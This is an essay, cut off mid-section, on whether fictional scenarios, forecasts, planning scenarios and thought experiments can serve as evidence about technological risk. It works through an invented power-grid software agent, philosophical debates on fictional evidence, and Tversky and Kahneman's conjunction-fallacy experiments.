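# Can a fictional future be a guide to real technological risk?

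## What a scenario narrative is and what it could be a guide to

A scenario narrative is a story of how the future could unfold, with particular events in a particular order. Novelists, film-makers, military planners, climate scientists, insurers and technology forecasters all write them. Many of these stories warn of what may follow if a society builds a certain machine or hands over a certain decision. The warnings often concern technologies that are new or do not exist yet, so there are few accidents on record.

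A story's value as a guide to real danger depends first on what its author is claiming, which isn't always obvious from the text. AI Impacts, a small think tank that tries to forecast artificial intelligence, once held a workshop where everyone wrote a short story about what they thought the future would be like. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the dated scenario AI 2027, took part. He recalls in the interview *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, on jasmi.news, that some people wrote dated timelines starting in the present. Others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035, perhaps including a conversation with her AI husband. Although everyone had the same instructions, it would make sense to check the timelines against actual events but rather odd to check the details of the character's day that way.

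### One power cut in several forms

An invented example makes the differences clearer. An electricity utility lets a software agent (a program that acts itself instead of only giving advice) control switching, the opening and closing of breakers that route current through the grid. When demand is highest, the agent gives a wrong command, and the control room operators miss it. The failure spreads from the utility's own lines across the region.

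| Step | Probability, given the steps before it |
|---|---|
| The utility lets the agent control switching | 0.5 |
| The agent gives a wrong command at peak load | 0.2 |
| The operators miss it | 0.3 |
| The failure spreads across the region | 0.1 |

The numbers, like the story, are invented. They cover one utility over the next ten years, and each is conditional on the steps before it. For example, 0.3 is the chance that operators miss the wrong command, given that the agent already controls switching and has given that command at peak load.

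As it stands this is a bare scenario narrative, a course of events with no hint of how its author wants it taken. A novelist might begin it like this:

> Marta was working the evening shift when the harbour lights went out, street by street. The agent had logged the switching order in green forty seconds earlier, but nobody in the room had read a green line for a year.

That is speculative fiction, a made-up story set in a world that differs from the present one in its technology or its society. The author asserts nothing about Marta or the forty seconds, so it would be silly to object that the evening never happened. If there is a claim about the world, it is that people stop reading screens that always reassure them, and the reader has to infer it. Kokotajlo is wary of learning from fiction for roughly this reason. He says most fiction writers want to entertain or to prove a point, and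 are not even trying to represent reality correctly.

Compare the same events with dates:

> In June 2029, the utility hands control of switching to the agent. In August 2031, during a heatwave, when demand is at its highest, the agent opens the wrong breaker. Neither operator on shift notices, and by nine in the evening the region has no power.

A scenario forecast is a scenario narrative with dates, which its authors offer as their best guess at what will happen. Every line is an assertion that anyone can check by 2032. A best guess can still be very unlikely to come true in every detail. Kokotajlo describes the future as a branching tree and puts the probability of his own scenario coming true to the letter at "extremely small". But an author who believed the numbers in the table could not honestly publish the August 2031 entry as a forecast, because on those numbers the agent probably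 gives no wrong command, and if it does, the operators probably catch it. The same events can still serve as a warning.

A planner would write something else again:

> In Future A, people keep control of switching, and demand grows slowly. In Future B, the agent takes over switching and runs it well for a decade. In Future C, the agent takes over, the operators miss one wrong command at peak load, and the region loses power. Is the control room we are about to build right for all three futures?

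Scenario planning is an organised method that builds several contrasting futures and tests decisions against all of them. Each of those futures is a planning scenario. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, analysed statements of the form "a scenario is…" across the planning literature. The scenarios there concern the future and forces outside the planner's control, take the form of a story, and should be possible and plausible. They also come in sets, whose members are meant as real alternatives to one another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, states in its *Annex I Glossary* that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". A planner who writes a scenario therefore claims only that it is coherent and could happen, so she has not made a mistake if a different future comes about.

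Defence planners routinely work this way. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that planners may argue about how likely a contingency is but prepare a response without waiting for agreement.

A risk analyst might drop the story form almost entirely:

> The harm is a power cut across the region, caused by a wrong switching command from the agent at peak load. The agent has control and gives the command, the operators miss it, and the failure spreads. The safeguards are a fixed limit on what the agent may switch at peak load, a second operator who must confirm, and relays that cut a failing line off from its neighbours.

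The threat-model version leaves out Marta and the heatwave and adds safeguards, which none of the other versions mentioned. A threat model is a structured account of what could cause a harm, the steps that could lead to it, and the safeguards that stand in the way. Its author claims that this route to the harm exists and that these safeguards are in place, and an engineer can check both claims line by line. A threat model can include probabilities but doesn't need them.

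Finally, a philosopher could take the agent and do this:

> Suppose the agent gives wrong commands exactly as often as the operators it replaced, but nobody can ever find out why it gives them. Is the utility more to blame for the power cuts the agent causes than it was for the ones the operators caused?

A person can ask this without caring whether such an agent will ever exist. A thought experiment is an imagined case with only a few features, used to test a principle or a concept (in this case one about blame). The philosopher's stipulations can be incoherent, but later events cannot prove them false. The boundary between thought experiments and fiction is not sharp. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), a paper on the theory of intelligence, treats speculative fiction as a long thought experiment that a whole society shares. It allows stories to suggest ideas, but holds that the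 support for those ideas has to come from independent evidence.

The amount of detail in a text is a poor guide to which of these forms it belongs to. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating catastrophic harm from advanced AI, reprints part of a questionnaire from the United States' Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. The questionnaire describes a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on Tuesday 19 September 2023, in a light wind from the southwest. It is as detailed as a thriller and has a date, as a forecast would. But it belongs to the 2024 round, when that date had already passed without an attack, and insurers only had to estimate what they would have lost.

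### Three ways of taking a story seriously

Readers can use a story in ways its author never intended, such as treating a novel as a prophecy or a forecast as a brainstorming exercise. It therefore helps to consider the reader's use of a story separately from the author's claims about it.

A reader who takes the power-cut story as a prediction expects it, or something close to it, to happen. The reader then needs evidence about how likely it is, such as the utility's purchasing plans, the agent's error rate in trials and the operators' record of catching mistakes. The reader also needs some reason to think these events more likely than the many other ways the decade could go.

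Another reader may care only whether such a thing can happen at all. Suppose a safety director believes that no single command could black out the region. If the story is sound, she has to give up that belief, however rare the event may be. The story proves that a blackout is possible if every step is feasible and can lead to the next, so it doesn't need error rates. For example, the agent must be able to open the breaker, and a failure must be able to spread through the grid. If any step is impossible, the proof fails, although there may be other ways the same harm could happen.

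The story can also help people find questions and weak points, and nobody has to believe it for this purpose. Readers might ask who reads the agent's log at peak load, or whether anything stops a failing line from causing neighbouring lines to fail. What people find when they take those questions to the real control room justifies the story, so it could be wrong in every detail and still be worth writing. Montgomery and Nelson (2020), in *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper on fictional scenarios in security policy, give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise built around an imaginary smallpox attack. The participants discovered, among other things, that hospitals had no capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash over policy.

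Kokotajlo describes something similar happening to writers. While his team was playing war games to prepare its scenario, some players proposed using very capable AI to build reliable lie detectors. This gave them an idea they had not considered before, that rival governments could verify a treaty by regularly questioning each other's leaders. The game raised a question worth asking, but it was no evidence that such a detector will ever work.

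Support for one of these uses does not carry over to the others. Dark Winter exposed a real lack of hospital capacity, but this was no reason to think a smallpox attack was more likely.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

A prediction requires some view of probabilities, and for new technology these are often unavailable. Decision theorists distinguish between risk and uncertainty, a distinction that goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. In a choice under risk, such as a bet on roulette, the person choosing knows the possible outcomes and the probability of each. Under uncertainty, she may know the outcomes, but she does not know their probabilities, or not precisely enough to use them.

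In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), an essay on the debate over nanotechnology, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson points out that people making real decisions may also not know what their options are, what could follow from them, which experts to rely on, or how to value the results. He calls this great uncertainty, and he thinks the effects of technologies that nobody has yet built mostly fall under it.

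The more common name in policy work is deep uncertainty, a situation in which the probabilities, and often the possible outcomes, are unknown or disputed. The definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* also covers cases where experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works or how to weigh one outcome against another. Whether uncertainty counts as deep depends partly on the decision being made. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) gives the example of a flood that scientists judge extremely unlikely, with a probability between 0 and 5%. Even with a range this narrow, flood managers may do better with methods for deep uncertainty if they would act very differently at 1% than at 5%.

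Not knowing which outcomes are possible is a separate problem from not knowing how likely they are. Carpenter and colleagues compare AI with new drugs. A doctor who worries that a drug may harm the liver knows what liver damage looks like and how serious it is, but not how often this drug causes it. For the most advanced AI systems, they argue, analysts cannot yet list all the harms whose probabilities they want to estimate. They propose that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios to lengthen the list, and that insurance underwriters, working independently, estimate the probability of each scenario and the losses it would cause.

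The power-cut example looks like a case of risk only because somebody made up the numbers. A real utility considering its first such agent might have decent figures, from its own logs, for how often operators miss a wrong command, but its figures for the agent's errors would be poor. It would have no figure for a kind of failure that nobody there had thought of, such as its agent and a neighbouring utility's agent each reacting to what the other had just done.

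The word "risk" also has a looser meaning. The IPCC defines it as "the potential for adverse consequences", which doesn't require that anyone know the odds, and most people who talk about the risks of a technology mean something like this. A deeply uncertain danger is still a risk in this sense, which is the one that matters when people ask whether a story can be a guide to risk.

### Possible, plausible and probable

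Scenario writers who don't give probabilities usually use weaker words, such as "possible", "plausible" and "probable". The futurist Joseph Voros sets out a widely used ranking of these words in The Voroscope's *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017). Possible futures "might" happen, perhaps through knowledge that nobody has yet; his example is warp drive. Plausible futures "could" happen given our current understanding of how the world works, including its physical laws and social processes. Probable futures are "likely to" happen, usually on the strength of current trends.

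An agent that blacked out the region through a physical effect still unknown to science would be possible in this sense, but neither plausible nor probable. The four-step story could fairly be called plausible, since it needs only breakers, software, a busy evening and inattentive people. Calling it probable would be a claim about how often such a chain of events runs to completion, which can't be determined from the story's coherence alone.

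"Plausible" is the hardest of these words to define. Here, calling a future plausible means judging that it is coherent and fits what is known, without giving it a probability. *Understanding “plausibility”*, a paper on scenarios for governing new technologies, finds no consensus on what the word means or how to apply it. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) requires enough evidence for a future to count as "occurrable", which is more than coherence but still doesn't require a probability.

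Planners have reason to call a future plausible rather than probable, since people may then be willing to think through one that they consider unlikely or would rather not face. But this works only if the audience understands the difference. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that even professionals often use the three terms interchangeably. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, later found in an experiment that participants took "probable" and "plausible" to mean much the same. If other readers do the same, a planner who calls Future C plausible, meaning only that it is coherent, will lead many of them to think she called it likely.

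## Whether a story can be evidence

An observation is evidence for a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A control-room log that records a wrong command from the switching agent is evidence that such agents make mistakes, because such a log would be very unlikely if they never did. The story of Marta's evening shift gives a reader almost no reason to change her mind about real agents, because a novelist who wants a blackout can write the same pages whether those agents are excellent or hopeless.

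Many people still reason from novels and films as if they were records of real events. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI, named the habit in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He found that more than half the time he brought up advanced AI, the first reply was about the Terminator films, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He objects to using these stories even as a starting point for discussion, though he doesn't accuse anyone of believing them. He gives four reasons for his objection, some better than others.

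### The needs of a plot

Even the most diligent science fiction writer, unlike a forecaster, has to keep readers interested. Yudkowsky borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who asked in *Existential Risks* (2002) when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and nobody to replace it. Such an extinction may be much more probable than heroes beating back an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch. Bostrom calls this good-story bias. If people get their sense of what is realistic partly from films and novels, they will overestimate the likelihood of futures that make good plots and find dull ones far-fetched.

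Bostrom would have people shift some probability from the exciting hypotheses to the boring ones. Some boring hypotheses are also fatal, so the total risk may go up, and this is no reason to worry less overall. In the power-cut example, a screenwriter would probably give the agent a grudge or add a hacker. Hardly anyone has seen a film in which a blackout begins with a column of green lines that nobody reads, because that would be dull to watch.

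Readers can correct, at least roughly, for a bias they know about, as they do with an estate agent's description of a house. The bias should also be weaker in a scenario forecast, whose writers are trying to be right and can include the dull years. Yudkowsky accepts that particular distortions can be corrected, but he thinks even a fully corrected story would fall short as analysis because of its form.

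### One line through the future

He makes the point with a parody in which a hero creeps aboard an alien ship carrying the only weapon that works. The weapon is a titanium sword with probability 30%, a crowbar with 20% and a black disc from the ruins of Stonehenge with 45%, and the last 5% covers minor possibilities too numerous to list. There is also a fair chance that someone else is holding it. Nobody can write a novel like this. Even when the characters are ignorant, the author has to decide every detail, down to the colour of a character's earrings. Each decision makes the whole story less probable, yet people discuss all of them under one short label, such as "The Matrix", as if they were a single idea.

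The premise is true, but it supports less than Yudkowsky needs. An accident report also follows one course of events without giving probabilities, yet investigators learn a great deal from it because the accident happened. An invented accident would lack that advantage even if its author gave the correct probability of every event.

An author can also state the uncertainty outside the story. Kokotajlo does this when he calls the exact sequence in his own scenario extremely improbable, and Carpenter and colleagues would leave stating the uncertainty to insurance underwriters. The story can be part of a forecast, though it isn't one by itself.

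### Where most of the evidence goes

Yudkowsky's third reason is that stories lead people to ask about overly specific possibilities. Someone who asks whether AIs will keep humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, has jumped to what Yudkowsky calls a "100-bit proposition" without the 98 bits of evidence needed to single it out.

A bit of evidence is the amount that doubles the odds on a claim. Suppose that ten yes-or-no questions settle how a regional power cut happened, such as whether the agent controlled switching, whether it was peak load, and whether the first fault was on the utility's own lines. Ten questions have 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers, and a novelist picks one. If nothing yet favours any set, the odds on the novelist's version are 1 to 1,023. Eight bits of evidence for that version multiply the odds by 2^8, or 256, to about 1 to 4, which makes it worth discussing.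 Seven more bits multiply the odds by another 128, to about 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

With 100 yes-or-no questions, there are about 10^30 possible versions of the future. Raising the odds of one version to 1 to 4 takes 98 bits of evidence, and reaching 32 to 1 takes only seven more. About 93% of the evidence therefore goes into singling out the hypothesis, before anyone argues about whether it is true. Someone who got the hypothesis from a film has skipped that work, so "Will it be like *The Matrix*, yes or no?" seems to have two similarly plausible answers.

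The number of bits needed depends on how much the question specifies. "Could a software agent's mistake black out a region?" covers an enormous number of the possible versions, so it needs far fewer bits than a question about Marta, the heatwave and the harbour lights. Yudkowsky's point is therefore a strong objection to arguing about the plot of a particular film, but a much weaker one to taking only a general kind of accident from it.

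A story's value as evidence also depends on how its author arrived at it. Kokotajlo's team ran war games before settling on a scenario, and they may have done some of the searching that Yudkowsky wants there. A screenwriter who invented a villain to meet a deadline did none of it. Both stories may sound equally confident, so a reader has to ask how each author came up with the story.

### Insight without evidence

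Wei Dai answered Yudkowsky in *Fictional evidence vs fictional insight* (2010), also published on LessWrong, a forum on reasoning. Dai agrees that fiction can't provide much evidence, but thinks it can provide insight, which he treats as a separate category. An ideal reasoner would have no use for insight, because it would already have worked out every consequence of everything it knows. People have limited time and limited brains, so they have left many of those consequences unexplored. Dai's examples came from one novel, Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which he says greatly influenced his life.

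Dai describes a main form of insight as a hypothesis that a person had never considered but should have given some probability all along. Imagine that the utility's safety director keeps a list of what could black out the region, such as storms, worn-out equipment and sabotage. She gives no attention to anything missing from the list. After reading about Marta, she adds "operators stop reading the log". Her list is now better, though she has learned no new fact about any control room. She can't learn from the story how much probability the new entry deserves, so she has to observe how her operators behave.

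This answers part of Yudkowsky's third reason. Locating a hypothesis takes a lot of work, and a novelist sometimes does a bit of it for the reader. But people can't always tell an insight from a distraction at the time. One of Dai's readers recalled that Orwell's *1984* had seemed to offer an amazingly useful new perspective but in retrospect had caused excessive paranoia. Another thought that in a saner world people would ask directly what could happen, rather than which barely plausible setting would make an entertaining book.

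That last complaint is fair as a point about efficiency, but Yudkowsky's own worry is harder to answer. He thinks the greatest damage comes when other people's imaginings replace one's own. A safety director who is thinking of *The Terminator* may check for a hostile machine and never consider a bored operator. Dai admits the danger and asks, without answering, whether people can learn to pick out the insights.

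### Precedents that never happened

Yudkowsky's fourth reason for keeping fiction out of the discussion is that people use it as a historical case. When he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, in the same tone they might use to ask about the fall of a medieval Italian city-state. Viewers didn't take the films as prophecy. He points out that they did not spend 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the films, in fallout shelters.

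Yudkowsky once treated a story as evidence himself. Somebody had argued that Vinge can't have expected brain-computer interfaces to increase intelligence much, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime*, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the abilities of a fictional character.

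This premise has some experimental support. *Learning from Fiction* (Currie, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024), a review by philosophers and psychologists, describes a 1999 study by Deborah Prentice and Richard Gerrig in which some participants thought a story was fiction and others thought it was fact. Those who thought it was fiction were more likely to accept false claims from it, such as that mental illness is contagious. But the evidence as a whole is mixed. The review also cites two researchers who think it more reasonable, for now, to conclude that fiction doesn't affect beliefs at all.

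Yudkowsky says he can't claim that Tunç "was" crippled, only that Vinge chose to depict him that way. He grants that this choice carries some weight as evidence, though it may or may not reflect Vinge's real expectations. A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Learning from counterfactuals*, goes further and sees no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from any other, as long as nobody mixes up what it refers to. So a story can be evidence about its author and, if the author knows the subject, indirect evidence about the world.

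A story is testimony about the future only if its author believes it, and that testimony is useful only if the author knows the subject. A novelist may not believe the future in her book, and a sincere forecaster may know very little about power grids. A scenario forecast largely meets the first condition, because its authors tell readers that they expect something like it to happen. Its value as evidence then depends on how good they are at forecasting.

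A reader of a novel has to work out which parts the author could be relied on to get right. Currie and colleagues use the example of Hilary Mantel's *Bring Up the Bodies*, about the court of Henry VIII. A reader can reasonably learn from it that Anne Boleyn was executed for treason, because historical novelists normally keep to the major known events. There is much less reason to conclude that Boleyn was as malign as Mantel's character, since the records are unclear about Boleyn's motives and Mantel claims the right to speculate.

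Novelists who write about the future have no major known events to keep to. A reader might trust a well-researched thriller on how a circuit breaker works, but the operators in it fail to notice a problem because the plot requires it. Screenwriters watch each other's films, so a hundred films about robot uprisings are not a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

### Arguments in costume

Testimony can't be the whole account, because scientists learn from invented cases without relying on anyone's word. Einstein imagined a physicist shut in an accelerating box, which led him to one of the principles behind general relativity. The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments Do Not Transcend Empiricism* (2002) that thought experiments are just ordinary arguments in vivid narrative form. He reasons that pure thought can't produce new facts about nature, so whatever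 a thought experiment teaches must come from things people already knew, explicitly or tacitly, plus some reasoning.

Norton uses a helicopter to show how thought experiments can contradict each other. A rotor that pushes a mass m of air downwards every second at speed v produces a lift of mv. If the rotor's radius doubles, it sweeps four times the area and moves 4m of air every second. If its rotational speed then halves, the air moves at v/2 and the mass moved each second falls to 2m, so the lift is 2m × v/2, which is still mv. Repeating these two steps for ever gives an infinitely large rotor that stands still and keeps the helicopter in the air. But a small rotor at rest produces no lift, and doubling its size any number of times doesn't change that, so an infinitely large rotor at rest produces no lift either. At least one of the two arguments must contain a false premise or a bad step,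 and we have to find it, as we would with any other argument.

The power-cut story can be analysed in the same way. Its premises are that the agent's commands take effect without confirmation, that people stop checking a message that has been right a thousand times, and that a failing line can overload its neighbours. Together they support the conclusion that one wrong command could black out a region. Marta and the harbour lights can be left out because the conclusion doesn't depend on them. If Norton is right, the story supports its conclusion exactly as well as other evidence supports those premises. An equally gripping story in which a sleepy operator catches the mistake is no reason to relax either, but it is a reason to look for the premise on which the two stories differ.

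A safety director could still learn something from the story, because she may have had all three facts in her files for years without putting them together. Norton limits his thesis to the natural sciences, although he expects it to be useful elsewhere, and the operators' habits are a matter of psychology.

If the argument alone supports the conclusion, it's fair to ask why we need the story. Dohrn (2016), in *Fiction and thought experiment*, describes this as a dilemma. Other forms of thinking can often replace fiction that contributes nothing distinctive, but when fiction does contribute something distinctive, it isn't guaranteed to follow the rules of science and philosophy, or even to be logically coherent.

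The philosopher Catherine Elgin gives fiction a more positive role. She starts from exemplification, the way a sample refers to some of its own features. A paint card in a shop, for example, exemplifies its colour but not its material. Because exemplification is selective, a model or picture that is strictly false can still give insight into what it represents, by displaying features they share and making it obvious why those features matter.

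Marta's story might exemplify how reassurance wears down attention. If so, it doesn't matter that Marta isn't real, or that a real failure would look nothing like hers. But the insight depends on reassurance having the same effect in real control rooms. The story can make that effect easy to recognise, but someone still has to go to a control room and see whether it happens there. People can also be wrong about which features of a story are exemplified and which are incidental. A viewer of *The Terminator* could take it to exemplify machines that hate people, or military systems that act faster than their commanders, and nothing in the film settles which.

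### Checking the mechanism

Gregory Currie, a philosopher who has worked on fiction for decades, is largely sceptical that people learn from it. In the 2024 review, he and his co-authors compare people who say novels have taught them things with pupils who assure their school that they learned French very well. Such assurances have some value, but schools still use exams to check what pupils have learned.

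The review's closest example to technological risk is *Fail Safe*, a 1964 film in which American bombers attack the Soviet Union by accident. The film purports to show how this could happen despite the controls at US bomber command. Currie and colleagues see nothing wrong with the method. Anyone who wants to know how a plan might fail before it does has to imagine a case that fits the plan and ends badly. If the film had represented the controls fairly, viewers would have had reason to think accidental war more likely than they had believed. But it is widely accepted that the film misrepresents the procedures, and the attack it shows depends on that error.

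So *Fail Safe* failed a test that was possible only because its mechanism was so definite. The review contrasts it with Henry James's *The Golden Bowl*, which readers admire for its psychology. There seems to be no way to check whether people would really behave as James's characters do, and his difficult prose may take up the attention a reader needs to question it. Thought experiments work best when they are short and stick to one precise problem. Novels have subplots, surprises and attractive characters, and a reader may come to share an opinion because she likes the person who holds it.

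Stories about technology usually make claims about both machines and people. An engineer can check whether a failing line would overload its neighbours. Whether three competent people would all ignore the same message at nine in the evening is closer to the kind of question Henry James wrote about, and a skilled novelist can make either answer feel inevitable. Researchers can at least test operators in a simulator, which they can't do with James's characters Maggie Verver and her father.

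The review also mentions that *Fail Safe* might be defended for making vivid how terrible the consequences would be if the system somehow failed. The film would then give no evidence about how likely failure is, and viewers would need a separate reason to think some failure realistic.

### Credible worlds

Economists have a similar difficulty with invented worlds. *Credible worlds* (Sugden, 2001) considers two famous ones. In George Akerlof's market for used cars, sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, and under his assumptions nobody trades. When buyers know too, trade takes place. Thomas Schelling places people of two colours on a checkerboard, each content to stay as long as about a third of their neighbours are the same colour. The board ends up segregated, although nobody wanted that.

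Akerlof and Schelling meant to say something about real markets and real cities, but Sugden argues that deduction from their models cannot establish such claims. If people lived on checkerboards, came in two colours and met Schelling's other assumptions, cities would be segregated, but that is a theorem, not a finding about Chicago. When economists use such a model to predict, they reason that a factor causes a result in the model and is also at work in the real world, then make an inductive leap to conclude that there is reason to expect the result there too.

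One way to justify the leap is to change the assumptions and see whether the result still holds. Sugden calls this robustness, and it shows which assumptions the result depends on. The other way is credibility, meaning that we can have more confidence in a model the better it works as an account of what could have been true. In a passage that the University of Basel's *Introduction on Modeling* quotes, he adds that the assumptions must fit both with each other and with what is known about causes in the real world.

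Anyone can try this on the power cut. Suppose we replace Marta with a team of three, the heatwave with an ice storm, and the software with another make. If the blackout still follows naturally, those details weren't important. Now suppose a second operator has to confirm every command. If the blackout then needs a string of extra coincidences, it depended on the missing confirmation, and the utility has something to investigate.

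A story is still weaker evidence than a model, because a novelist chooses the outcome as well as the rules. Schelling chose only the rules, and anyone with coins and a grid can repeat what happened on his board. In Marta's world, people who see a thousand green lines miss the one that matters because the author wrote it that way. So even the first step of the reasoning, that the factor causes the result in the invented world, rests on the author's judgement. War games fall in between, since the players can do things the organisers didn't choose.

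With a new technology, the second step is missing as well. Until a utility hands switching to an agent, the factor isn't at work anywhere, so even a very credible story can support only a conditional claim about what would follow if one did.

### "It's only science fiction"

People who are wary of fictional evidence can make the opposite mistake and dismiss a danger because it appears in novels. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book on the dangers of advanced AI that includes an invented story about an AI called Sable. On the book's website, in *Isn’t this AI stuff just science fiction?*, they respond to this kind of dismissal with the example of the atomic bomb.

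H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel, *The World Set Free*, in 1914. He was right about the energy source, but his bombs burn for days instead of exploding all at once. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt, urging the United States to build an atomic bomb before Germany did. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a Roosevelt who had first read about the idea in Wells and threw the letter away as science fiction. The real Roosevelt took it seriously and set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium.

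Szilard had read the novel. He later recalled that he came across it in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and that because of Wells he understood what a chain reaction would mean and wanted to keep his patent on it secret. This is close to what Wei Dai means by insight. Wells gave Szilard a picture of the consequences but no grounds for thinking that a chain reaction would work. Those grounds came from physics, above all from the discovery, some months before the letter, that uranium nuclei can split. Wells himself borrowed his physics from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, to which he dedicated the novel.

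The case shows that we can't dismiss a danger just because novelists have written about it. Novelists write about what makes a good book, whether or not it is coming, so a danger's appearance in fiction leaves its probability about the same. Correcting for what Bostrom calls good-story bias removes the extra confidence people picked up from films, but it doesn't justify a probability lower than the other evidence supports.

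But the bomb can't show that science fiction is usually right. Yudkowsky and Soares could choose it as an example because it came true, while faster-than-light ships, teleportation and antigravity are at least as common in novels and haven't been built. They don't claim that science fiction is usually right, and they advise ignoring fiction in most cases and examining the technology directly.

Many people who call a danger science fiction also mean, more reasonably, that nothing outside fiction yet points to it, that it would need several other inventions that still exist only in fiction, and that anyone who finds it credible has probably read too many novels. This would have been a decent argument in 1914 against someone who expected atomic bombs only because Wells had described them. By 1939 it no longer worked, because Szilard could point to experiments on uranium.

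## Why detail makes a story more convincing and less probable

A story may be very unlikely even if good evidence supports every step, because all of the steps have to happen. A claim that several things all happen is a conjunction, and it can never be more probable than any one of its parts: P(A and B) ≤ P(A). For example, operators can miss a wrong command only if an agent gives one, so wrong commands must be at least as common as missed wrong commands.

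To find the actual probability, we multiply the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the chain. The figures in the power-cut example are already in that form:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003

The whole story has a probability of 3 in 1,000, although none of its steps is outlandish. Even the least likely step has a probability of 1 in 10, more than thirty times that of the whole story.

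Suppose the novelist adds that the blackout begins after dark and that the harbour district loses power first. If each detail has an even chance, given everything before it, the probability falls to 0.003 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00075, or 3 in 4,000. The story is now a quarter as probable, though most readers would probably say the details improved it.

These two details are decoration, but the operators' failure to notice the command is part of the mechanism because the blackout depends on it. A critic could object that the airport might lose power before the harbour, but the utility would be in just as much danger. Evidence that operators catch 99 out of 100 wrong commands, however, would cut the third figure from 0.3 to 0.01 and the probability of the whole route from 0.003 to 0.0001.

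The 0.003 is also the probability of only this one route to a regional blackout. A regional blackout is at least that likely, because it could happen in other ways.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

People often judge the more detailed story to be the more probable one. To test this, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983, *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*) asked 245 students at the University of British Columbia in April 1982 to rate the probability of events in the following year, on a scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half the students judged the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The others judged the chance of an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood.

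In July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Again, one group judged the outcome alone and another judged it together with a possible cause. The averages below are geometric means, which reduce the effect of a few very high guesses.

| Who judged | Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | With the cause |
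|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood drowns more than 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

The forecasters who read about Poland gave an invasion and a suspension together more than three times the probability that their colleagues gave a suspension from any cause.

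No individual forecaster broke the conjunction rule, because each judged only one version of the question. Someone who gave 0.47% to the invasion and the suspension might have given 0.5% to a suspension alone, if asked. Perhaps the other group hadn't thought of Poland. If so, the detailed question reminded its readers of a real danger, and the low estimate was the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman describe the earthquake as a reminder. They also suspect that the oil question had a smaller effect because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind.

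The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is further from the truth. Someone who feels more worried after reading a good scenario will have trouble telling whether it gave her an insight, in Wei Dai's sense, or was simply well told, because the two probably feel much the same.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that a good story can mislead because readers find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has happened, and this higher number raises their estimate for the two together. In the power-cut story, the chance of a regional blackout is 0.1 once the command has been missed, but the chance of reaching that point is only 0.03. The whole story therefore has a probability of 0.003, and a reader who puts it at 0.1 overestimates it by a factor of about thirty.

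Tversky and Kahneman got a clearer result with a Mr F., described as picked at random from a health survey. They asked 115 students whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. These students saw both statements, and 58% still chose the second. The researchers then removed the causal link by making an unrelated Mr G. the one who was over 55, and the error rate fell to 29%. So the most persuasive details are often the ones that seem to explain the outcome, which unfortunately are also the ones a careful reader wants from a scenario.

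Adding a motive can also make a crime seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When the list said he had killed an employee, 23% of the students thought this more likely than that he was a drug addict. When it said he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did, although he might have killed the employee for many other reasons. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it is reasonable, fairly likely in itself and not obvious, and scenario writers look for causes with much the same qualities.

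They think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warn against using them as the main way to judge probability. One of their reasons applies equally to comforting stories, such as a manager's detailed account of ten quiet years with the new agent. People tend to overrate the probability of a chain of likely steps, such as a plan that goes well, compared with that of a failure that could happen in many unlikely ways. If the utility's plan for introducing its agent has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of success given the steps before it, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance of success.

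### What people mean by "probable"

The most famous of these experiments is about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and she cared deeply about discrimination as a philosophy student. Most people think she is more likely to work in a bank and be an active feminist than to work in a bank.

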